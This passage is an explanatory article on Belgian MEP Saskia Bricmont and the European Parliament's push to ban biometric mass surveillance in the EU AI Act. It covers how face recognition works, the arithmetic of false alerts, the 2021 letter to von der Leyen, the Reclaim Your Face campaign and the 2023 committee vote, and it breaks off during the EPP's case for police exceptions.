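# Saskia Bricmont and the push to ban biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act

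## Who Saskia Bricmont is and what the ban would cover

Saskia Bricmont is a Belgian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019 for Ecolo, the green party of French-speaking Belgium. She belongs to the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of green and regionalist parties. She was among the members who wanted the European Union to outlaw biometric mass surveillance. Campaigners use that phrase, which is not a legal term, for the untargeted monitoring of people in public spaces by their faces or other bodily traits. Supporters of a ban got their opportunity when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Bricmont signed a letter asking for a ban that month.

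She has done most of her parliamentary work on LIBE, the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs, which deals with policing, borders and privacy. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation close to the German Greens, she also sat on the trade committee in her first term, and in 2022 she joined Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator control of a target's phone. *Saskia Bricmont*, her author page at the online magazine Social Europe, includes an article she wrote after the inquiry ended in 2023, about how the struggle against illegitimate surveillance had outlasted it. Her work on Pegasus is good evidence that she cares about surveillance, but it is rather weak evidence of her views on face recognition, because spyware targets chosen individuals while street cameras record everyone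 who walks past.

Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont* listed her as the group's vice-coordinator in LIBE in October 2022, while Parliament was working on the AI Act. By March 2026 the group listed her as coordinator, the member who organises its work in the committee and helps share out its files. She still spends a good part of her time on surveillance and policing. The European Parliament's *Saskia BRICMONT* lists a March 2026 speech on a Greek court's decision about Predator, another spyware product, and her work for the group on an agreement between Ecuador and Europol, the EU's police agency.

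### From camera image to alert

Face recognition in a public place starts with ordinary video. Software marks the faces in each frame, a step called detection, which on its own does little more than count people. The software then crops and straightens each face, and a neural network converts the crop into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The network is trained to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones from photographs of different people. The system compares the new template with a watchlist, a set of templates that the operator prepared earlier, for instance from police photographs. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the system sends an alert if a score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen. An officer would then normally look at the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

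*Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021), a study for Greens/EFA, describes live face recognition in much these terms and calls it the most controversial use of the technology. The study distinguishes it from verification, where a person cooperates to prove who they are. A phone verifies its owner by comparing a new template of their face with one stored template. A camera used to find wanted people performs identification, which means comparing each passing face with everyone on the list.

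This difference affects the number of errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A stranger who picks up a phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. A station camera with a watchlist of 10,000 people makes 10,000 comparisons for every passer-by. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match per passer-by is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. With 50,000 passers-by a day, the police would receive around 500 false alerts. Raising the threshold for a match would reduce false alerts, but the camera would miss more of the people the police are looking for. Actual error rates depend on lighting, camera angle and software quality, but a longer watchlist always makes false matches more likely.

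The other objection, which better software would not remove, is that to find one wanted person the system has to make a template of everyone, including people whom no one suspects of anything. Ragazzi and colleagues argue that even a targeted search for a single individual can collect data indiscriminately on everyone present. Opponents therefore speak of mass surveillance even when the watchlist is short.

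### Inside and outside the ban

The campaign most opposed remote biometric identification (RBI), which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. In real-time RBI, the comparison happens as people pass the camera, so airport police could receive an alert about a traveller while she is still in the building. Ragazzi and colleagues describe a case of this sort in Belgium, Bricmont's own country. In 2017, Brussels Airport acquired four cameras with face recognition software for the airport police, without the knowledge of the Belgian body that supervises police data. That body later ruled that the use did not meet the conditions for a lawful deployment.

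In post RBI, the search comes later and uses recorded footage. For example, a detective takes a face from a shop's security video a week after a burglary and runs it through a database of police photographs. The software may be identical, but here the police already have an event to investigate and can search backwards through whatever recordings exist.

Two related technologies don't need to identify anyone. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions from biometric data, as when recruitment software scores a job applicant's nervousness from their face and voice. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, as when an advertising screen guesses whether a viewer is a man or a woman and changes the advertisement. A law that prohibited only identification would cover neither. In 2021, Ragazzi and colleagues reported that emotion recognition was marginal in Europe compared with face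 recognition, although Nice had included it in its "safe city" projects. They also found that most RBI deployments were still local experiments.

*Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, the Greens/EFA campaign page, called for a ban on cameras in streets, at demonstrations or at events that identify people, monitor their mood or movements, or follow where they go. It also objected to technology that classifies people because they look nervous or dress differently. Unlocking a phone by face would stay legal, as would other checks that a person is who they say they are. On that reading, an airport gate could check a traveller's face against her passport photograph, but a camera in the same airport could not check every face against a police list.

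The line separates two uses clearly, but it is less reliable for separating two kinds of equipment. Ragazzi and colleagues judged that authentication systems posed no present risk of biometric mass surveillance, but that a change in the law could alter this because many of the databases behind them hold data on millions of people. The group's short list also has no separate entry for post remote biometric identification (RBI), so it is unclear whether a camera that "identifies you" includes one whose footage the police search a month later.

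It is unclear exactly where Bricmont herself would draw these lines. Apart from the letter of April 2021, there is no known statement in which she goes through the uses one by one. The campaign page shows her group's position and is only indirect evidence of hers. Patrick Breyer, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak wrote the opinion article on biometric surveillance and the AI Act that Greens/EFA lists there.

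### Who handled the AI Act for the Greens

An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. In Parliament, a committee takes charge of the proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the lead author of Parliament's changes. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. Members propose amendments, the rapporteur and shadows merge many of these into compromise texts, and the committee votes. The full Parliament then adopts the amended text as its negotiating mandate. The governments of the member states agree on their own position in the Council. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet in closed talks called a trilogue, which the Commission also joins. If they reach a deal, Parliament and the Council must each approve the final text before it becomes law.

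The LIBE committee and IMCO, the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, jointly led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the rapporteurs as Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their text became Parliament's mandate in June 2023. The Greens/EFA shadow rapporteurs were Van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, in IMCO and Lagodinsky, a German, in LIBE. Bricmont sat in LIBE but held neither post.

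The people in those posts had much of the influence over the wording. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), a 351-page document that the two committees' staff prepared for the vote that May, includes a single compromise amendment covering Articles 1 and 2, on the law's purpose and scope. If the committees adopted it, the competing amendments from individual members would fall without a vote. Bricmont is not named on any of the Greens' own fourteen amendments to those articles, which all come from the same four members: van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky, Alexandra Geese and Alviina Alametsä.

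The opening articles only partly settle the matter, because the prohibitions are in Article 5. Parltrack, an independent database that gathers Parliament's published records by member and by file, allows a broader check. In December 2024, its list of Bricmont's amendments had 1,937 entries, none concerning the AI Act. This doesn't show that she was indifferent, since members commonly leave amendments to the colleague who shadows the file, and Bricmont had large files of her own. But her amendments give no basis for crediting her with drafting the Greens' version of the ban.

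### Her amendments on Europol and Eurodac

The texts on biometric data that Bricmont did sign concern police and asylum databases. Parltrack lists her as the Greens' shadow rapporteur on a reform of Europol's mandate, which dealt with the agency's use of personal data in criminal investigations, its exchanges with private companies and its research into new tools. Parltrack's *Activities of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2020/0349(COD)* lists 180 amendments to the reform under her name. Amendments often have several signatories, and the list does not identify them, so these may not be hers alone. They were also only proposals. The reform's final wording was negotiated, and Parliament approved the reform by 480 votes to 143.

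Amendment 437 comes closest to the subject of the ban. The Commission had proposed that Europol could process sensitive data, including biometric data that uniquely identify a person, only where this was strictly necessary and proportionate for fighting crime within the agency's remit. Bricmont's version prohibited such processing unless it met the same test. It also required safeguards for the person concerned and forbade Europol to single out a group of people solely on the basis of such data. The change from "allowed only where" to "prohibited unless" makes little practical difference, since the same test decides both. It makes prohibition the default, which may matter in a dispute, but Europol could still process the data if it met the test. The amendment dealt with what Europol may do with data it holds, while the campaign wanted a prohibition on scanning crowds.

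Bricmont was stricter about research. Europol was to gain the power to train and test algorithms, and she proposed that it do so only with anonymised data, which would probably have made it hard to develop face recognition from real case files. Amendment 460 would have required independent experts to audit any resulting technology before and after deployment, partly to make sure it did not contribute to mass surveillance.

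Amendment 449 tied the Europol reform to the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. If Europol's data protection and fundamental rights officers thought a project could produce a high-risk AI system under the coming law, the project would need explicit authorisation from both the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, and the group of national and European parliamentarians that scrutinises Europol. Without that authorisation, Europol would have to drop the project. Bricmont tabled nothing on the AI Act itself, but she tried to use its categories to restrain Europol.

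Eurodac, the other file, is the EU's database of biometric data from asylum seekers and people who cross its borders irregularly. It began with fingerprints, and the reform added facial images. Bricmont again acted for the Greens in LIBE, and Parltrack's *78 Amendments of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2016/0132(COD)* contains the texts of her amendments. The draft before the committee required member states to take biometric data from children as young as six. In amendments 173, 205 and 232, she proposed raising the age to eighteen for asylum applicants, people caught crossing a border irregularly, and people brought ashore after a rescue at sea. All three amendments also proposed banning officials from using force or coercion.

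Bricmont's Amendment 176 would still have let officials take biometric data from minors aged six and over to protect and identify victims of trafficking and missing children, provided they recorded their reasons. If someone's age was in doubt and no document proved it, the authorities would have had to treat the person as a minor. As with Europol, Bricmont accepted that the authorities would run a biometric database and tried to limit whose data it could hold and for what purpose. The demand to ban biometric mass surveillance in public spaces, by contrast, was based on the view that no safeguards would be enough for some uses.

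## The 2021 letter and the reasons for a full ban

Bricmont's first known step on face recognition came a year before the letter, with an oral question titled "Facial recognition and identification in publicly accessible spaces", listed in Parltrack's *8 Oral questions of Saskia BRICMONT*. Members use oral questions to ask the Commission or the Council for an answer in the chamber, though Parliament's leaders decide which ones reach the agenda. Her list has no dates, but Parltrack's *8 Oral questions of Nora MEBAREK*, the list for a French Socialist, dates a question with the same title to 1 March 2020. The question is also listed for a Belgian liberal, in Parltrack's *10 Oral questions of Hilde VAUTMANS*, and for a German member of the Left, in *6 Oral questions of Cornelia ERNST*, so it had support well beyond the Greens.

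Eleven days earlier, on 19 February, the Commission had published its white paper on artificial intelligence. A leaked draft had raised the possibility of a moratorium on face recognition, but the published version did not mention one, according to Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*. This may well have prompted the question, but Parltrack gives only its title, not its wording. The question is evidence that Bricmont was interested in the subject by early 2020, but not that she already wanted a ban.

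### What the forty members objected to

In March 2021, according to EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021), 116 MEPs asked the Commission to include in its coming AI law at least the possibility of banning some uses. It is not known whether Bricmont was one of them, but she did sign a more specific letter in April. The press reported on a leaked draft of the law on 13 April, and two days later she and 39 other MEPs wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and five other commissioners.

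Patrick Breyer (2021), a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, published the letter and heads its list of signatories. The rest are listed alphabetically, so Bricmont's eighth place does not indicate her role in the letter. About half of the signatories belonged to Greens/EFA. The three Belgians were Bricmont, her Ecolo colleague Philippe Lamberts and Tom Vandendriessche of the far-right Vlaams Belang.

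In principle, the signatories welcomed the leaked draft's prohibition on indiscriminate surveillance, but they thought it would apply to almost nothing because it covered systems that affect "all natural persons", and no system monitors everyone on Earth. They wanted the prohibition to cover any untargeted surveillance, however many people it reached.

They objected most strongly to the next paragraph, which exempted public authorities, and private companies acting for them, when they used such systems to safeguard public security. Governments justify mass surveillance on grounds of public security, so the paragraph would have exempted the bodies most likely to carry it out. I think this is the letter's strongest point, because it depends on the draft's own logic rather than on a forecast.

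The legal precedent the signatories cited, the Data Retention Directive, is less decisive. This EU law made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications until the Court of Justice annulled it in 2014. The Court objected to the law's lack of limits, and in 2020 it accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security could order general retention for a limited time.

Another part of the draft set conditions for biometric identification in public spaces. The signatories feared that these rules would legalize what was then illegal. Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, with some exceptions. One exception applies where a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Without such a law, an authority that wanted to use the cameras had no legal basis for doing so.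 A detailed EU regulation on their use might provide one.

Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, had given some support to the premise. According to The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020), she told reporters that the GDPR as it stood "would say 'don't use it'" about automated facial recognition, because nobody can obtain consent from a crowd. Her remark does not settle whether the police may use it, since they mostly work under a separate directive with its own conditions.

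The signatories also wanted to outlaw the automated recognition of gender, sexuality, race or ethnicity, health status, disability and "any other sensitive and protected characteristics". They argued that such software sorts people into crude categories and contributes to discriminatory policing. This demand was separate from the one on identification and very broadly worded. Age is a protected characteristic in EU law, so on a literal reading the ban would have covered software that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. It would also have covered a medical tool that looks for signs of disease in a consenting patient's face, and the letter has no exception for either use.

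The letter also contains an unsourced claim that a majority of citizens wanted a ban. That October, EUobserver's *MEPs back EU facial-recognition ban for police* reported that 55% of Europeans in a recent survey opposed face recognition in public spaces. This roughly supports the claim, although some of those opposed would presumably still accept it in the search for a kidnapped child.

### False alerts and the "99%" figure

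The signatories gave three reasons for a ban: the technology wrongly reports large numbers of innocent people, discriminates against under-represented groups and has a chilling effect on a free society. Of these, the complaint about false reports depends most on how well the software works.

Take a hypothetical station that 100,000 people pass through in a day, ten of whom the police want. Suppose the system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, after comparing each face with the whole watchlist. It then produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,990). Three quite different numbers could go by the name of "error rate":

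| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 100 of 109 | about 92% |
| Wanted people whom the system misses | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Other passers-by whom it wrongly flags | 100 of 99,990 | 0.1% |

If *p* is the share of passers-by who are wanted, *d* the share of wanted people the system detects and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are false is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. When *p* is tiny, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones even if *f* is small.

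In October 2021, Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* gave "error rates of up to 99%", without a source or a definition. The figure is quite possible if it means the share of alerts that are false. If the hypothetical crowd contained one wanted person instead of ten, the same software would produce about 100 false alerts for every 0.9 correct ones, raising that share from 92% to 99%. The share therefore depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on the software. The figure cannot sensibly mean that the software gets 99% of faces wrong, since the station would then receive some 99,000 false alerts a day.

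A text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, attributes an error rate of 81% to researchers at the University of Essex but, like the Greens, does not specify what the 81% is a share of.

Figures like these also go out of date. If better software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the hypothetical station would receive about one false alert a day alongside its nine correct ones. Officers could check that one by hand. Council of Europe (2019) correctly noted that such software is probabilistic and can never be 100% reliable, but eyewitnesses are not fully reliable either, and the police still use them. False alerts can justify a ban on bad systems, or a ban until systems improve, but they are a poor reason for a permanent ban.

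### Objections that better software would not answer

The discrimination complaint is partly about accuracy. If software misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than others, they will face more wrongful stops. Better training data may narrow the gap, but lowering error rates overall is not enough, because halving every group's rate leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. The European Data Protection Supervisor's blog post *Facial recognition* (2020) adds that developers who try to remove the errors need ever more sensitive data and will never have enough to remove them all. Trying to fix the errors therefore also harms privacy.

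The other part concerns whom the police look for and where they put the cameras. Privacy International's *Our response to the Westminster Hall Debate on Facial Recognition*, written about Britain, points out that a watchlist may draw on custody photographs, which include thousands of innocent people. If the police have stopped one community more than others, its members will be over-represented in those photographs, and even software that matches every face correctly will reproduce the imbalance. Accuracy can also add to the harm when systems recognise sensitive characteristics, since one that could reliably tell who was gay would be more dangerous in the hands of a hostile government than one that guessed.

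More accurate recognition also makes the chilling effect worse. Some people stay away from demonstrations because the police might learn that they were there, and they have less to fear from cameras that rarely recognise anyone. In the open letter *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, AlgorithmWatch and more than fifty other organisations described the underlying objection as the loss of anonymity in public. AlgorithmWatch later applied this objection to Pride marches in Hungary in *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*, where marchers had an obvious reason to avoid identification.

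The argument is weak in one respect, which is that the 2021 signatories gave no estimate of how many people change their behaviour. That number must depend on what people believe about the cameras as well as on what the cameras do. Strict legal limits might reassure some people, but I would not expect them to help much, because a passer-by cannot tell from looking at a camera whether a judge has authorised it to search for faces that day.

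Opponents also argue that exceptions require surveillance infrastructure to be in place beforehand. If the police may use face recognition to find a missing child, they need it within hours, so the cameras, software and watchlists must already exist. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event* reports legal scholar Catherine Jasserand's view that searching footage later also depends on constant recording. Drawing on the Greens' study of deployments in Europe, the French AI news site ActuIA similarly warned that cameras and microphones stay in place even when switched off.

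This argument holds however accurate the technology becomes, but it proves less than its supporters want. Police could bring mobile cameras to one place for one day. Many cities have also had ordinary security cameras for years, and a ban on biometric identification would not remove them. The ban could prevent the purchase and installation of recognition software, and the steady pressure to use it more once a city has paid for it. How strong that pressure would be depends on future governments, and people can reasonably disagree about how far to trust them.

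### The Commission's proposal and von der Leyen's reply

Greens/EFA's *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies*, a study that the group published, presented states with a choice between banning biometric recognition, at least in publicly accessible places, and "the road to totalitarianism". On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed something in between. Article 5(1)(d) prohibited the police from using real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, unless the use was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

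- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of a perpetrator or suspect of an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the member state concerned.

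The European Arrest Warrant, which EU countries use to hand suspects over to one another, lists 32 kinds of offence, from terrorism and murder to fraud. In *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung im öffentlichen Raum*, Bauer (2021) argued from German law that only especially serious crimes could justify the intrusion, and that fraud was not one of them. Renaissance Numérique also judged the exceptions relatively broad in *Encadrement des technologies de reconnaissance faciale* (2022), a French comparison of France and the United Kingdom.

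Von der Leyen (2021) answered the forty members on 10 May in a letter addressed to Breyer. She told them that the leaked text did not reflect the Commission's final position. She agreed that mass surveillance technologies could have a chilling effect on democratic principles, and that "unconditional" use of RBI could make people feel under constant surveillance and discourage them from assembling. But she thought that conditions could make the technology acceptable, and that it might greatly help to find missing children or stop an imminent terrorist attack.

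She then said that police would need clear indications that one of the listed situations existed, as well as express authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, and that their use of real-time RBI would be limited in time and place. A member state that wanted to use it would also have to pass its own rules.

That requirement is a fair answer to the signatories' narrow concern about a legal basis, since the EU law alone would not authorise use of the cameras. It does less to address their political concern, because a government that wanted to authorise them would now have an EU model to copy. The campaigners kept raising the point, and Pressenza (2024) reports their complaint that the AI Act would set terms for using such systems, which no EU law had done before.

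Von der Leyen relied on technical remedies for discrimination. The Commission would class all RBI systems as high-risk and require an outside assessment before they went on sale, good-quality data, testing, and a check by two people. These measures address unequal error rates but do little about a watchlist that over-represents one community. Her reply does not address the infrastructure argument.

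The members had also asked for a far broader ban than the prohibition, which covered only real-time use by the police. Post RBI, and RBI by private companies, would be legal under the AI Act if the system met the high-risk requirements. Those using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation would mainly have to tell people about it, with stricter rules in fields such as policing, employment and migration. The demand to outlaw the recognition of gender, sexuality, ethnicity and disability therefore failed at this stage.

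It is doubtful that the letter led the Commission to replace the general exemption for public security with the three listed purposes. The proposal came out six days after the letter, and the leaked draft dated from January, so the Commission may have changed the text weeks before anyone signed the letter.

### Reclaim Your Face and the missing signatures

Outside Parliament, the main pressure for a ban came from the Reclaim Your Face campaign. *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (El Bouchikhi, 2020), a report on a Greens/EFA workshop, recounts that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, had called for a ban in May 2020 with Breyer's support. Twelve civil society groups launched the campaign that November, according to EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020).

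Its main tool was a European citizens' initiative, an official petition that asks the Commission to propose a law. The organisers needed a million signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven EU countries. Even then, according to EDRi's *ECI*, the Commission would only have had to meet the organisers and reply formally. It could still have refused to propose a ban.

Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of support form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021) gives the collection period as 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022. The final count, in Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*, was 78,092 signatures, less than 8% of the target. Almost 30,000 came from Germany, which was still less than half of the national minimum of 67,680.

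Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) gives the organisers' explanation for the low count. Only six of about ninety initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, and all six had bought targeted advertising on social media, which a campaign against surveillance could hardly do. The pandemic also kept volunteers off the streets. These are reasonable excuses, and a low count doesn't refute the survey in which 55% opposed the technology, since answering a pollster takes less effort than signing an official form. But the count does suggest that few people felt strongly about the matter.

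The campaign had more success with institutions. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance practices. Their support carries more weight than the organisers' claim to have got "a mention of a ban" into the Commission's proposal, because the regulators were not promoting a petition. Some local results are also easier to trace. In May 2021 Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would have flagged unusual behaviour in the city centre, after a complaint from the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

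Bricmont's connection with this is slight. Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021) publicised the letter she signed and another from 16 April on AI and discrimination. Sixty-one members signed at least one of the letters and fourteen signed both, but it is not known whether Bricmont signed both. The page lists four members of Parliament as supporters of the campaign: Breyer, Marcel Kolaja, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Kateřina Konečná.

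Bricmont's declared meetings since July 2024 include two with EDRi, one about Europol and one about a directive on child sexual abuse. In September 2025 she met Freedom Not Fear, a group that campaigns against surveillance, to discuss mass surveillance. All three meetings took place more than two years after the citizens' initiative closed.

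## How Parliament came to adopt a ban, October 2021 to June 2023

Parliament first backed a ban on 6 October 2021, almost six months after the letter, in a resolution on the use of AI by police and courts. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, 2021). It had no legal force, but it showed that a majority wanted stricter rules than the Commission had proposed that April.

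According to European Parliament (2021), LIBE had already held a hearing on the subject on 20 February 2020, ten days before the date of the oral question on facial recognition. Bricmont sat on that committee, so the hearing may have prompted the question as much as the Commission's white paper did. But others did the work on the resolution. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, was the lead author, and Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)* lists Breyer as a shadow rapporteur, with 38 amendments.

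In the resolution, members called for a permanent ban on the automated recognition of gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and other biometric or behavioural signals in publicly accessible spaces. For face recognition by the police, they asked only for a moratorium until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, and they exempted systems used solely to identify victims of crime. They also wanted to ban the use of private face databases such as that of Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from the internet. They asked the Commission to stop any police processing of biometric data that led to mass surveillance in public, if necessary by taking legal action against member states.

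Greens/EFA announced the result as a vote for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, which fairly describes the last demand. The moratorium was weaker because it would end once the technology met the standards. A member could vote for it and still accept police exceptions later. Fewer than 377 members therefore probably supported a permanent ban on face recognition at that point. Even so, some members of the European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, thought the text went too far. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that Parliament rejected their amendments the day before the result.

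Later that month Greens/EFA published the study by Ragazzi and colleagues, which gave the debate concrete cases, including the face recognition at Brussels Airport. In Hamburg, the police had used face recognition software to search video recorded around the violent protests at the 2017 G20 summit. The city's data protection commissioner ordered them to delete the resulting database of face templates, but a court overturned the order. The Commission's prohibition would have applied only to cases like the airport, because the Hamburg police searched recordings, so a ban covering both cases had to be broader.

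### The liberals change sides

Members proposed 3,300 changes to the AI Act in 2022, according to the total Vestager later gave in the debate recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). Bricmont proposed none of them. Van Sparrentak, one of the Greens' two negotiators, said in the same debate that the talks had taken a year and a half and hundreds of hours. The Greens later claimed credit for several results, including environmental standards and a duty to assess the effects of risky systems on fundamental rights. Because the text was made up of compromises, it is hard to trace these results to the group's own amendments.

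The Greens and their usual allies, the Social Democrats (S&D) and The Left, held roughly 255 of Parliament's 705 seats, too few to win a vote on the ban by themselves. Renew, the liberal group, held about a hundred seats, enough to give the four groups a narrow majority if all their members voted the same way.

Renew's position changed during 2022. Tudorache, a liberal and one of the two lead authors, had opposed a ban earlier that year, arguing that the police had a legitimate use for face recognition. By September he was telling Politico that "the mood has changed" and that most of his group supported a ban, Biometric Update reported in *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. He explained that exemptions for the police would be very difficult to control. This objection would apply even to a system that raised no false alerts.

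Some liberals remained opposed. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian member of Renew and former Commission vice-president, wrote in June 2023 that he was against a complete ban on real-time face recognition. He wanted courts to be able to authorise it for particularly serious crimes, and he argued that nobody in Europe would develop a technology that nobody was allowed to use. But Tudorache's change of mind mattered more than an ordinary member's would have, because he and Benifei were responsible for the compromise text.

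In November 2022, negotiators from four political groups who supported a ban met in Parliament with twenty organisations representing the 76 members of the Reclaim Your Face coalition, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Benifei promised to seek a complete ban and said the Commission's version had two loopholes, because it did not cover private spaces or searches of recorded footage. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said she would reject biometric surveillance systems even if they made no errors. She also objected that the AI Act would initially exempt the EU's own large databases, including Eurodac, the asylum database on which Bricmont had worked.

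At the meeting, Lagodinsky also reported that the liberals accepted a ban on mass surveillance in principle but had not yet agreed to a list of prohibited uses. Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for Renew, warned that Germany was the only member state opposed to the technology, so campaigners would have to put pressure on governments at home. Breyer lists contributions from eight members, including van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, but none from Bricmont. Ten members co-hosted the event, but he names only Benifei, so it is unclear whether Bricmont was a host.

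### The committee vote of 11 May 2023

The LIBE and IMCO committees adopted the compromise text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour, including Bricmont and the ten other Greens who took part.

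Bricmont voted for the text as a whole. Her vote is weaker evidence that she supported the ban, because 26 EPP members also voted in favour although their group opposed that part. The committees voted separately on biometric identification, and the lead authors had expected a close result. Agence Europe reported that 58 members supported the ban, 10 opposed it and 36 abstained. The published roll call covers only the final vote, so it does not show how Bricmont voted on the ban. She is unlikely to have opposed it, given the letter she had signed and her group's position.

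The Left was the only group that did not support the final text. Four of its members voted against and two abstained. Their complaints were partly about subjects other than the ban. Kateřina Konečná, for example, who had backed the Reclaim Your Face campaign, told Parliament in June that the text allowed employers to monitor workers with AI without their consent.

### What the mandate prohibited

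The prohibitions in Parliament's text went well beyond those in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a summary with the same title as the debate, lists Parliament's prohibitions. The table compares those on biometric data with the Commission's proposal.

| Practice | Commission's proposal | Parliament's mandate |
|---|---|---|
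| Real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for all users, without exceptions |
| Post RBI | Legal under high-risk rules | Ban, except for police prosecuting serious crimes with a court's permission |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics | Mainly a duty to inform people | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Mainly a duty to inform people | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education |
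| Untargeted scraping of facial images | No specific ban | Ban on using it to build face databases |

The first provision removed the exceptions for real-time RBI and extended the prohibition to private users. A supermarket, for instance, could not have compared every customer's face with a list of suspected shoplifters. The police could not have done this in a train station either, even with a judge's approval to search for a murderer.

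The rule on post RBI was a compromise with the EPP. It would have let the police search recorded footage to prosecute a serious crime, but only after a court had authorised it. Under that rule, the Hamburg police would have had to persuade a judge before running their software. Nobody else could have used post RBI. The police could not have searched old footage simply to see who had attended a demonstration, because a crime had to have taken place already. But bystanders in the footage would have had to rely on the judge to keep the search narrow.

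The ban on categorisation met most of a demand that had failed in 2021. It covered systems that infer characteristics such as gender, ethnic origin, citizenship status, religion or political orientation, or sort people by them. It would have outlawed advertising screens that guess a viewer's gender.

Members voted to ban emotion recognition only in four settings where people, such as job applicants or travellers at a border, have little chance to refuse it. The border ban would probably have stopped projects like iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial of a lie detector for travellers that Parliament had criticised in its 2021 resolution. Shops, advertisers and insurers could still have used emotion recognition on their customers.

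The scraping ban covered an earlier stage, the collection of photographs. It would have barred companies such as Clearview AI from building or expanding face recognition databases by indiscriminately gathering images from the internet or security cameras. Without such a database, a photograph of a stranger is much less useful for identifying them, because there may be nothing to compare it with.

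Greens/EFA described the result in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) as a vote to "fully ban" biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. In *AI Act*, her account as a liberal negotiator, Melchior similarly announced an end to mass surveillance. Both slightly overstated the ban. It fully covered real-time RBI in public, but the exception for recorded footage allowed some of what the campaign had wanted to prohibit. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group who voted for the text in committee, and Cornelia Ernst of The Left both told Parliament that they also opposed identification after the event.

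Migration was the other large gap. Systems that authorities use in migration, asylum and border control to detect, recognise or identify people were listed as high-risk, so they were legal under conditions. A person crossing a border irregularly therefore had less protection from identification than a commuter at a station. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the bans in *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) but criticised them for leaving out migrants at the borders. European Civic Forum made the same criticism in *A missed opportunity* (2023) and regretted that members had rejected stronger complaint arrangements.

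Bricmont is not known to have commented on this gap, although she had tried to limit the biometric data that authorities could take from asylum seekers.

### The case for letting the police use it

The EPP had lost the separate vote in committee, but it tried again before the plenary vote in June, with amendments that would have restored exceptions like the Commission's. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, made perhaps the best argument for them in the debate of 13 June. He told Parliament that 76% of abducted children who die do so within the first three hours. Searching recordings a day later may help convict the killer, but it would be too late to save the child.

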